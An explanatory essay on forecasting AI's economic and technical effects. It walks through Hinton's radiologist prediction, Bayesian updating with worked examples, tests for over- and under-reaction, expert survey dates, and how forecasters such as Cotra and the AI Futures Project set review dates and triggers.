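Economists often try to predict which jobs AI will affect by rating how many of a job's tasks it could do, which they call the job's exposure. Exposure is a forecast of AI's capabilities, but people use it to forecast AI's effects. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, published in September 2026, compares exposure with actual use. The two often agree, but some of the gaps are very large. Medical secretaries had a predicted usage rate of 61% but an actual rate of 16.8%, because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes held them back.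 Special education teachers, at 70.9%, and laundry and dry-cleaning workers, at 49%, used AI about twice as much as predicted. Chatbots can't do physical tasks such as ironing, but these jobs also involve planning, looking things up and writing to people.

### The radiologists

The longest-running forecast of AI's effects with a clear outcome comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize. At an event in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at the most.

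The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since 2016. Employers had 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

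The first of Hinton's two forecasts, about AI's ability to read images, did fairly well. By CNN's count, 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US regulator has approved are for radiology. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits him with foreseeing that AI would match or exceed physicians' performance. That is generous, because matching a doctor on a set of scans isn't the same as reading whatever comes in during a night shift, and he had said it would happen within five years. Still, his forecast was a useful guide to AI's ability to read images.

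Hinton was wrong about how AI's ability to read scans would affect radiologists' jobs. He explains why in an interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One reason is that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper or easier to get. If a radiologist can read scans faster, each scan costs less, and doctors order more of them. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and an ageing population and wider health insurance also added to the demand.

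Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans, and AI halves the time each reading takes. If their other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, each scan now takes 25% less of their time overall. Hospitals would have to order a third more scans to keep every radiologist busy, and if they ordered 50% more, they would have to hire. A forecaster who knows only what the AI can do therefore can't tell whether employment will rise or fall.

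The other reason was that Hinton didn't know what radiologists do. He had based his picture on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted of interpreting scans. Most radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Rules mattered too, because Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it isn't clear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour.

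Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, but says he was "way early". He told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about timing but not direction, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That defence works for his forecast about reading scans but not for his advice to stop training radiologists, because their number went up. He now says he doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer of them in future.

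If American hospitals had followed the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would have started running short in 2021. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so the hospitals couldn't have fixed the shortage until several years after they resumed training. A radiologist writing in The New Republic in 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such forecasts, and by then the field had the largest shortage in its history. Those few people can't account for a national shortage, but the forecasts probably didn't help.

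This doesn't prove that AI won't reduce employment elsewhere. Hinton thinks call centres are different, because faster answers won't lead people to make many more complaints. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests now let their staff spend longer on the harder calls. Both are forecasts of how much work customers and companies will want done, and someone could check them against hiring figures in a few years.

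### Use and results

In these few cases, people who foresaw AI's capabilities were not obviously better at foreseeing its effects. Cotra expected strong benchmark results but greatly underestimated revenue. Hinton was roughly right about image analysis but wrong about radiologists' jobs. The virologists knew their subject best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the laboratory trial's result.

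The errors seem to follow a pattern. Forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI, whether measured in dollars or working hours, and overestimated the effects of that use: how many novices would finish their laboratory work, how much time developers would save, how many radiologists would lose their jobs, and how many Americans would name technology as their top worry. A person can start using AI in an afternoon, but these effects come only after several further steps.

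The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that AI models get more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI offers revenue as a possible counterexample, since companies wouldn't pay nearly five times as much in a year for something useless. But revenue can also rise because customers are experimenting or fear falling behind, and it rises long before anyone knows whether the spending paid off.

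The pattern may not last. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and the first developer trial used models from earlier that year, so both results describe systems that are now old. METR's second study already points towards a real speed-up. If effects come later than use, forecasts that were too high in 2025 could look too low by 2028, and anyone who routinely marked down forecasts of effects would then underestimate them.

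The measurement problem is likely to get worse, because as a tool becomes normal, fewer people will agree to work without it for comparison. The team with the method for catching failing training runs should expect this in its trial with 40 outside researchers. It can run the trial before releasing the code, while nobody yet depends on the method. It can also give everyone the same experiments instead of letting them choose, as METR is considering for its next study, though the experiments may then be less like real work. The team should also count the researchers who decline to take part and ask them why, because if the method works well, those who would gain most from it may be the ones who decline.

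## Working out how far new evidence should move a forecast

After the laboratory trial, forecasters cut the share of AI-assisted novices they expected to succeed from 27% to 7%. Whether they cut it too far depends on how surprising the result would have been if AI did help novices. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, turns that judgement into a revised forecast.

### One revision, step by step

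Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that an AI system will complete month-long research projects without help by the end of 2030. (The numbers here are invented.) The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the fast trend in AI progress since 2024 will hold, and a 70% chance that progress will fall back to its earlier rate. The chance of reaching the milestone is 70% if the fast trend holds and 20% if it doesn't. The forecast is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35%.

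A company then releases a model that gets a high score on a test of research skills. Before the release, the forecaster thought a score that high was 60% likely on the fast trend and 15% likely on the slow one. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the fast trend holds in 300, and the high score appears in 180 of them. The slow trend holds in the other 700, and the high score appears in 105 of them. The fast trend therefore holds in 180 of the 285 futures with the high score, or 63%.

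The forecast for 2030 becomes 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.52, so one good score raises it from 35% to 52%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds on the fast trend were 3 to 7. The score was four times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one, so we multiply the odds by four, which gives 12 to 7, or 63% again. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the forecast shouldn't move, however dramatic the news looks.

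The 15% is probably the hardest figure to estimate, because people struggle to imagine how a result could happen if their favourite explanation were wrong. If the score was 30% likely on the slow trend, the ratio is only 2, and the forecast rises to 43% instead of 52%. The forecaster should write down both likelihoods before the result arrives, because almost any score looks predictable afterwards.

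Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on the forecaster's list. A score that was 2% likely on the fast trend and 0.5% likely on the slow one also has a ratio of 4, so it gives the same 63%. But that score was very unlikely on either trend, so the forecaster should look for a third explanation. The test's answers could have leaked into the training data, or progress could now be faster than either trend.

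### Two benchmarks that move together

Suppose the same model also scores high on a second test with the same likelihoods, 60% and 15%. A forecaster who multiplies the odds by four again gets odds of 48 to 7, or 87%, and a 2030 forecast of 64%.

That would be correct if the two scores were independent once the trend is known, but scores on AI benchmarks rarely are. The same model is usually tested on all of them within a few days, and a better training method tends to raise every score at once. The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely the second score was under each trend, given the first score. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the other, the second score might be 90% likely on the fast trend and 75% likely on the slow one. The ratio is then 1.2, and the 2030 forecast rises from 52% to 54%.

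Expert opinions can overlap in the same way, since two experts who both rely on METR's time-horizon chart are mostly repeating one piece of evidence. A randomised trial of whether researchers finish their work sooner with AI is more informative, because it can find no speedup even while every benchmark is rising.

### The direction of the next revision

The forecaster in the example could have worked out both possible revisions in advance. There was a 28.5% chance of the high score, which would raise the forecast to 52%. Without it, the chance of the fast trend would fall to 17% and the forecast to 28%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised forecasts average 35%, the same as the original forecast.

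Under Bayes' rule, the average of a forecaster's possible future forecasts always equals the present one, so a forecaster who expects to move up or down on average should make that change now. For example, someone who forecasts 2040 but expects, on average, to forecast 2035 by next year should forecast 2035 today.

The rule covers only the average change, so a forecaster can still know which direction is more likely. In the example, the forecaster had a 71.5% chance of moving down by about 7 points and a 28.5% chance of moving up by about 17. Questions with deadlines often behave like this. If some kind of AI accident has a steady 5% chance each year, its chance within four years is 18.5%. If no accident happens, the forecast should fall to 14.3% after one year, 9.8% after two and 5% after three. More than four times out of five, a perfect forecaster will lower the number every year until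 the deadline. A steady drift in one direction is therefore weak evidence that someone is reacting too slowly.

### A test for moving too little or too much

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of someone's forecasts. It compares two quantities:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast.
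- **Uncertainty** is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

If a person updates a forecast by Bayes' rule, its movement (the sum of its squared changes) will on average equal the uncertainty removed. For example, before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of two heads is 25% and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty the two tosses remove.

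For a single revision from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty removed simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). This averages zero because *q* equals *p* on average. It is also zero whenever *p* is 50%, so the test can't detect a mistake in a revision that starts there.

Now suppose a forecaster's probability for an event goes from 30% to 45%, 60%, 75%, 90% and then 100%. The movement is 4 × 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.10. The uncertainty removed is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, about twice as much. The forecaster seems to have under-reacted, repeatedly giving too little weight to evidence that the event would happen.

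But a single smooth path can't prove under-reaction. If a law has to survive five votes and the forecaster knows the exact chance of winning each one, the forecast could correctly rise through these same steps, and it would do so 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, the law loses a vote and the forecast falls to zero, sometimes from as high as 90%. Those falls bring the average movement up to 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe, so his chances rise a little each day he avoids one.

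A single path with a lot of movement is more informative. If the forecasts go 30%, 60%, 30%, 70%, 40% and 100%, the movement is 0.79. Someone who follows Bayes' rule would move at least that much at most 27% of the time, since otherwise their average movement would exceed 0.21. Such a path is a reason to suspect that the forecaster isn't following Bayes' rule, but it doesn't prove it.

For a reliable result, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all the forecasts. A sensible forecaster whose questions all start at 30% needs about 15 resolved questions to reach that total, and one whose questions start at 5% needs more than 60. The test also works on unresolved questions, because the rule holds between any two dates, so it is especially useful for long-run forecasts. If a team's probabilities for 2040 swing widely every year without getting closer to 0% or 100%,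 the team can see long before 2040 that something is wrong.

### How forecasters revise in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement in the forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so over-reaction seems to be a stable habit. Rounding and careless typing could explain some of the extra movement, but only implausibly large errors could explain all of it.

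In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how revising forecasts relates to accuracy, using 515 people and 481 questions from a tournament of this kind that ran from 2011 to 2015. They grouped the forecasters by how often each one revised and by how much the forecast changed each time. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the scores given earlier.

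| Typical revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.15 |
| Large and frequent | 0.19 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.20 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.22 |

The median forecaster made 1.6 forecasts per question, and the typical change was about 19 points. Even superforecasters made only about five forecasts per question, and they changed them by 11 points at a time.

Small revisions go with accuracy mainly because people who start from a good first forecast have less to correct. The data don't support advising people to make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller, the scores got worse by up to 4%. Revisions 20–30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but finished much better, and they also read more of the news links on the site.

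The benefit of training fits this explanation. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of instruction that covered how often similar events happen and how to combine sources. It didn't tell them to make small changes, but their revisions were 12% smaller and their accuracy improved by 8–10%. But re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, so confirming an old forecast isn't the same as reconsidering it.

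Bad first forecasts could explain why forecasters moved too much by one measure and not far enough by the other. Someone who starts at 5%, climbs to 60% and then sees the event happen has moved a lot for someone who began nearly certain it wouldn't happen, but should have moved further. The strength of the evidence may also matter. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If a forecast starts at 50%, news with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move it only to about 55%, while news with a ratio of 20 should move it to about 95%.

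AI forecasters get plenty of both kinds, such as daily anecdotes about chatbots and an occasional model that doubles the previous record. That is a reason for caution in applying the tournament results. The median question there lasted 81 days, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that small steps may not be best where information arrives in a few large pieces, as in drug trials. A forecaster who follows AI should probably revise often but expect most of the total movement to come from a few large revisions. (The AI Futures Project publishes regular updates, and its dates got only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).)

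### What the ESPAI dates can show

Over four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. These dates can't establish that the field keeps reacting too slowly to new evidence, though it looks that way because each one is earlier than the last.

Moves in a forecast date are harder to judge than moves in a probability. Probabilities only run from 0% to 100%, so a 30-point move is always large, but a 12-year move may be large or small depending on how unsure people were. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected dates could come from a rational person if the possible dates are spread widely enough. To test dates, an analyst has to compare the sum of the squared moves with the fall in variance. The ESPAI moves of 2, 12 and 5 years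 give 4 + 144 + 25 = 173. If the standard deviation had started at 40 years (an invented figure), a fall to just under 38 would account for all 173. However, the rule applies to the mean date, and the ESPAI date is a median.

If a forecaster gives a milestone a constant 2% chance every year, the median is always about 34 years away, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without the milestone. A forecast that stays about 30 years away, as in Platt's law, is therefore not always a sign of bad reasoning.

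The ESPAI dates should move later as time passes without HLMI, if nothing else changes. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. By December 2024, nearly all of that time had passed without HLMI, which alone would have pushed the 50% date beyond 2061. It moved 19 years earlier instead, so the researchers must have seen strong evidence of faster progress, or the survey must have reached different people.

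The changes in AI Impacts' survey forecasts probably reflect both researchers changing their minds and changes in who was surveyed. Each round used a new sample, and the largest change came just after ChatGPT's release, when AI Impacts also began inviting authors from more venues. The headline dates alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

The best check is to ask the same people twice, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did with a survey from 2019. Researchers who had taken part in 2016 moved their combined 50% date from 2062 to 2076, while newly contacted researchers gave 2060. The repeat group was small, and its shift wasn't statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also warns that the 2019 team reworded the definition of HLMI, so much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with the other rounds. Still, the newcomers' answers alone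 would have suggested that opinion had stayed the same, when the people who answered twice may have become more sceptical.

The more distant dates are noisier. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% dates in the four rounds were 2138, 2164, 2116 and 2098. Researchers are unlikely to have learned enough between 2016 and 2022 to justify a 26-year delay, and then enough in one year to justify moving the date 48 years earlier. Analysts' choices also affect the dates. Adamczewski's way of combining the 2023 answers shifted the 50% date by more than the HLMI date moved over all four rounds.

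Medians of probabilities can mislead too. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds, according to Portfolio. Many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their answers.

### The same panel, nine months apart

LEAP avoids the sampling problem. In the summer of 2025 it asked its panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is agriculture and level 10 is the rise of humans. LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

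| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cover the 264 people who answered both times. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed half the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often rated most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. Their larger shift fits their record of underestimating AI, since they had more to correct.

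Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Because 26% moved more than one level, the average squared change was above 0.26. The experts' 2026 answers, which put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, imply a variance of roughly 1.2. In nine months of a 15-year wait, people therefore moved as much as they should after learning about a fifth of what there is to learn about AI's effects by 2040.

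A good part of the movement was probably noise, though those months may have been that informative. 11% of people moved sharply towards predicting a smaller effect, even during a period of rapid progress. The levels are vague, and few people would remember what they had answered nine months earlier. The group averages are more trustworthy than any one person's change in answer.

During the same wave, evidence arrived that should have moved a longer-run forecast. METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from there. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon has, that would take under nine months even at the slowest of METR's three estimated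 rates. One model can be an outlier, but a panellist who still expected eight hours only by 2030 would have needed a reason to expect a sharp slowdown.

### Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields she named an easier task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with two AI models doing much of the checking.

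| Field | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
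| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, and a rough count is consistent with that. Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. About 60% of the time had passed by mid-August, so at an even pace three would have been done, and she counted roughly four. A difference of one task could easily be luck, especially since the fourth depends on how the mathematics paper is graded. AI systems had found proofs for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper.

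Cotra's forecasts of larger changes were harder to update. In her January post, she had given a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2026. In August, she wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for such extreme milestones.

Her first reason was that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI might therefore complete them early whether or not full automation is close, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is near 1. If early completion was 70% likely with full automation close and 50% likely otherwise, the ratio is 1.4, and a 10% forecast rises only to 13%. If the ten tasks were a good sample of everything a researcher does, the ratio might be 4, and the forecast would rise to 31%. The right ratio depends on how well the tasks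 represent a researcher's work, which can't be determined by counting milestones.

Cotra's other reason was that people whose views she respects had told her in January that she was probably too bullish. If they were right, her 10% was too high then, and the evidence since may only have justified it. But they had the same information she had in January, and events since then have supported her view. She should therefore give their opinion less weight, which makes this reason weaker than the one about the choice of tasks.

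Leaving the forecast at 10% would also have changed what it implied, because the deadline was getting closer. If the 10% was spread evenly over the year, a forecaster who had learned nothing new should have cut it to about 4% by mid-August. Someone who still said 10% would have been giving full automation about two and a half times the monthly chance they gave it in January.

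## Setting review dates and triggers

Cotra's 10% needed revising by August because the year was running out, even though nothing had happened to settle the question. That kind of revision is easy to forget, so a forecast should come with a date for its next review and a short list of events that would prompt an earlier one.

### How long to wait

If a measure doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a team that reviews its forecast once a year can be using a figure one-eighth of the current value.

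The right review interval depends mostly on how fast the measure changes. The table shows how much three measures from earlier sections grow in three months and in a year at their recent rates. The last column gives the longest wait that keeps an old figure within a factor of 1.5 of the current one. That wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1.5), or about 0.585.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Longest wait |
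|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 times | 6.9 times | 2.5 months |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 2025 rate | 5.3 months | 1.5 times | 4.8 times | 3 months |
| Share of US work hours that involve generative AI | 29 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 17 months |

A sensible forecast already allows for growth, so the main purpose of a review is to check whether growth is faster or slower than expected. Suppose a team assumes the slowest of METR's three doubling times for the time horizon, 196 days, but the fastest, 89 days, turns out to be right. The horizon will be about 1.5 times what the team expected after three months and 4.7 times after a year.

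Reviewing more often than every few months doesn't help much, because the measurements are noisy. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covered about two doublings, while the trends in this example are only about half a doubling apart after three months. A single new model's result wouldn't be enough to tell which trend was right, and a team that revised its forecast every month would mostly be reacting to noise.

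The best time for a review also depends on when decisions are made. If a lab sets its budget in October, a review in September is more useful than one in November, whatever the doubling time.

### Forecasts that were old when they came out

Publication can take so long that a forecast is due for review before anyone reads it. Researchers answered the latest ESPAI survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later. In July 2025 a forum user asked for surveys more recent than the 2023 round (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*). Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they appeared 14 months later.

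Over 21 months, a measure that doubles every four months grows about 38-fold. AI Impacts published the survey in the same month that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, so the respondents' date of about 2054 for such a result was already out of date. Portfolio noted the age of the data but didn't treat the results as less significant because of it. That's fair for opinions that probably change slowly, such as the 72% of respondents who wanted more AI safety research, but much less fair for dates.

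Even a fast survey can go out of date while people are filling it in. Three days before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this result was already close to the median year-end forecasts of experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours). It was above the public's median of 3 hours.

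The expert median was below the trend, apart from the bad timing. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, longer than any of METR's estimates for the 50% horizon. Extending the trend since 2023 would have given a forecast of nearly six hours.

One easy remedy is to print the cutoff date for the evidence beside the forecast, so that readers know which news it can't include. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It revised them to take in new developments and names April 2025 as the official cutoff for their content.

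### Why fixed dates and triggers are both needed

A trigger is an event, fixed in advance, that starts a review before its scheduled date. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (late December 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo listed the evidence he would look for and how it would probably change his forecast. If AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, he would expect full automation of coding sooner, and if it doubled or less, he would expect it later. He would also expect it sooner if benchmark trends kept their pace, because he thought they would more likely than not slow within a year or two. If good data on coding uplift appeared, he would at least redo the model's inputs.

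The list commits him in advance to which way each result would shift his forecast, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But he didn't say by how much, and only the revenue entry has thresholds.

In the same post, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, that he would come back to it in "a month or three", and that he expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier then. Under the rule that a forecast should equal the average of its possible future values, he should have moved part of the way at once. Instead, he kept his median and widened his range. Three months later he moved the median about a year and a half earlier, though he gave public evidence as the reason.

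Triggers alone would bias a forecast, because people announce successes and rarely announce that nothing happened. A team that reviewed its forecast only when a company released an impressive model would keep revising toward faster progress. At a scheduled review, the team also has to count the things that didn't happen. But a team with only scheduled reviews would have kept using LEAP's year-end figure until the next one, months after Mythos had made it obsolete.

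The simplest trigger is a result outside the forecaster's range. Even good ranges produce false alarms. If a team gives well-calibrated 80% ranges for ten measures, about two results will fall outside them by chance. Two extra reviews are manageable, but a team following fifty measures would get ten and soon ignore them. That team should follow fewer measures or use wider ranges.

Some triggers should concern the measurement itself. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because the cost of building longer tasks and timing people on them rises steeply. If the source for a question stops publishing, the team should review the question then, while it can still find a replacement. Someone also has to be responsible for watching each trigger, since an event everybody is supposed to notice can easily go unrecorded.

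### What to write down at each review

A review record needs six entries: the old forecast, the new evidence, the new forecast, the reason for the change, any changed definitions and the next review date. The middle column below gives these entries for Kokotajlo's revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The right-hand column is an invented record for the team with the method for catching failing training runs. That team gave a 20% chance that three of five software libraries would include the method by the end of 2029.

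| Entry | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | The team, January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 50% chance of automated coding by late 2029 | 20% |
| Evidence | METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | One library added the method in November 2027 |
| New forecast | 50% chance by mid-2028 | 43% |
| Reason | Time horizons double every 4 months, not every 5.5; coding needs a horizon of one year, not three | Methods that ended up in three libraries were three times as likely as the others to be in one by this stage |
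| Changed definitions | METR's enlarged set of tasks replaces the old set | One library merged into another, which takes its place |
| Next date | About July 2026, if updates are quarterly | July 2028, or when a second library adds the method |

The team multiplies its earlier odds of 1 to 4 by a likelihood ratio of 3, which gives new odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Because the team wrote down the ratio, a colleague who disagrees with the new figure can dispute the ratio.

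People who don't keep such a record have to reconstruct it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI going back to 2018, drawn mostly from old posts and messages. Kokotajlo's median was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2027 at the end of 2022, 2028 in early 2025 and the end of 2030 in January 2026.

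Some of these entries are shaky. The 2070 date is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040 that he had once entered on Metaculus. The largest revision, 20 years in less than one year, is listed without a reason, and the November 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", which isn't the same event as AGI. Lifland moved his median from 2050 to 2038 to 2035 between 2022 and the middle of 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why he made either change. These are two of the most careful forecasters in the field, and a researcher who revises a forecast once a year will remember less.

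The record also contains small errors. The December 2025 post puts Lifland's median for automated coding in mid-2032, but the April 2026 post gives that earlier median as early 2032.

### Four updates from the AI Futures Project

The group published updates in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026, so readers can see how the same people revise their forecasts under different conditions.

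The December update moved the dates later mainly because the group had changed its model. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved five years later. About two of those years came from a smaller speed-up from AI research tools before that point, partly because the old model contained a bug and an assumption about diminishing returns that nobody had noticed. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Revised estimates of the other inputs added the last year, of which only about 0.6 came from AI progress that was slower than the group had expected.

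Evidence accounted for most of the April change in the forecasts. METR's trend was faster, and three new models had stayed on it. Lifland's median for automated coding moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also made a change that wasn't on his December list. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if each takes four months. It removes somewhat less time in the group's model, where later doublings are faster.

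In its April post, the AI Futures Project tentatively promised an update every quarter. It published the next one on 16 August, four and a half months later, and called it "Q2.5". Other publications and changes to the model had delayed it. The forecast dates barely changed, though the group felt somewhat more confident in them after adding the estimates from coding uplift and company revenue.

In August the authors also changed what the dates mean. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but the authors had hardly thought about it, and some had assumed no slowdown. Since August the forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Such a change can move a date even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance by mid-2028 after allowing for a 10% chance of a slowdown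 that would rule that date out, the same beliefs without the slowdown give 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The median moves earlier, and someone who compared it with the April figure would think the forecaster had become more bullish.

The November update came about three months after August's and made the largest change of the year, mostly because of METR's investigation of progress at Anthropic. On a strict yearly schedule from December 2025, all three of the 2026 revisions would have come out together, and nobody could have separated the effects of the evidence and the new definitions.

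### How the press read the December revision

Several newspapers described the December update as a retreat. *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The group replied in January and listed three errors.

Some articles implied that the group had once been confident that AGI or something like it would arrive in 2027, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Most of the articles also compared the old mode with a new median, which is usually later than the mode, so part of the apparent delay came from switching statistics. The third error was attributing Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The group's website showed results with Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland expected automated coding more than two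 years later than Kokotajlo did.

The group takes some of the blame for the second error, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. The newspapers were right about the direction, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The lesson is to publish the old and new figures side by side, with the same statistic, milestone and person's name on both.

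### Official schedules

Few institutions promise to revise a long-run forecast on a fixed date. AI Impacts left six years between the first two rounds of its survey, then ran one a year until 2024. LEAP surveys more often, with eight waves between the summer of 2025 and May 2026, or about one every six weeks. However, nearly every wave covers a new subject, and the eighth was the first to repeat a question from an earlier one, so LEAP seldom shows how an answer has changed.

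A panel of scientists backed by about thirty governments published editions of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and February 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decided that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year, so the team added two shorter "key updates", on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards that November. Readers still had only the January edition for more than eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mainly synthesizes other people's research, so its forecasts can be older than the report.

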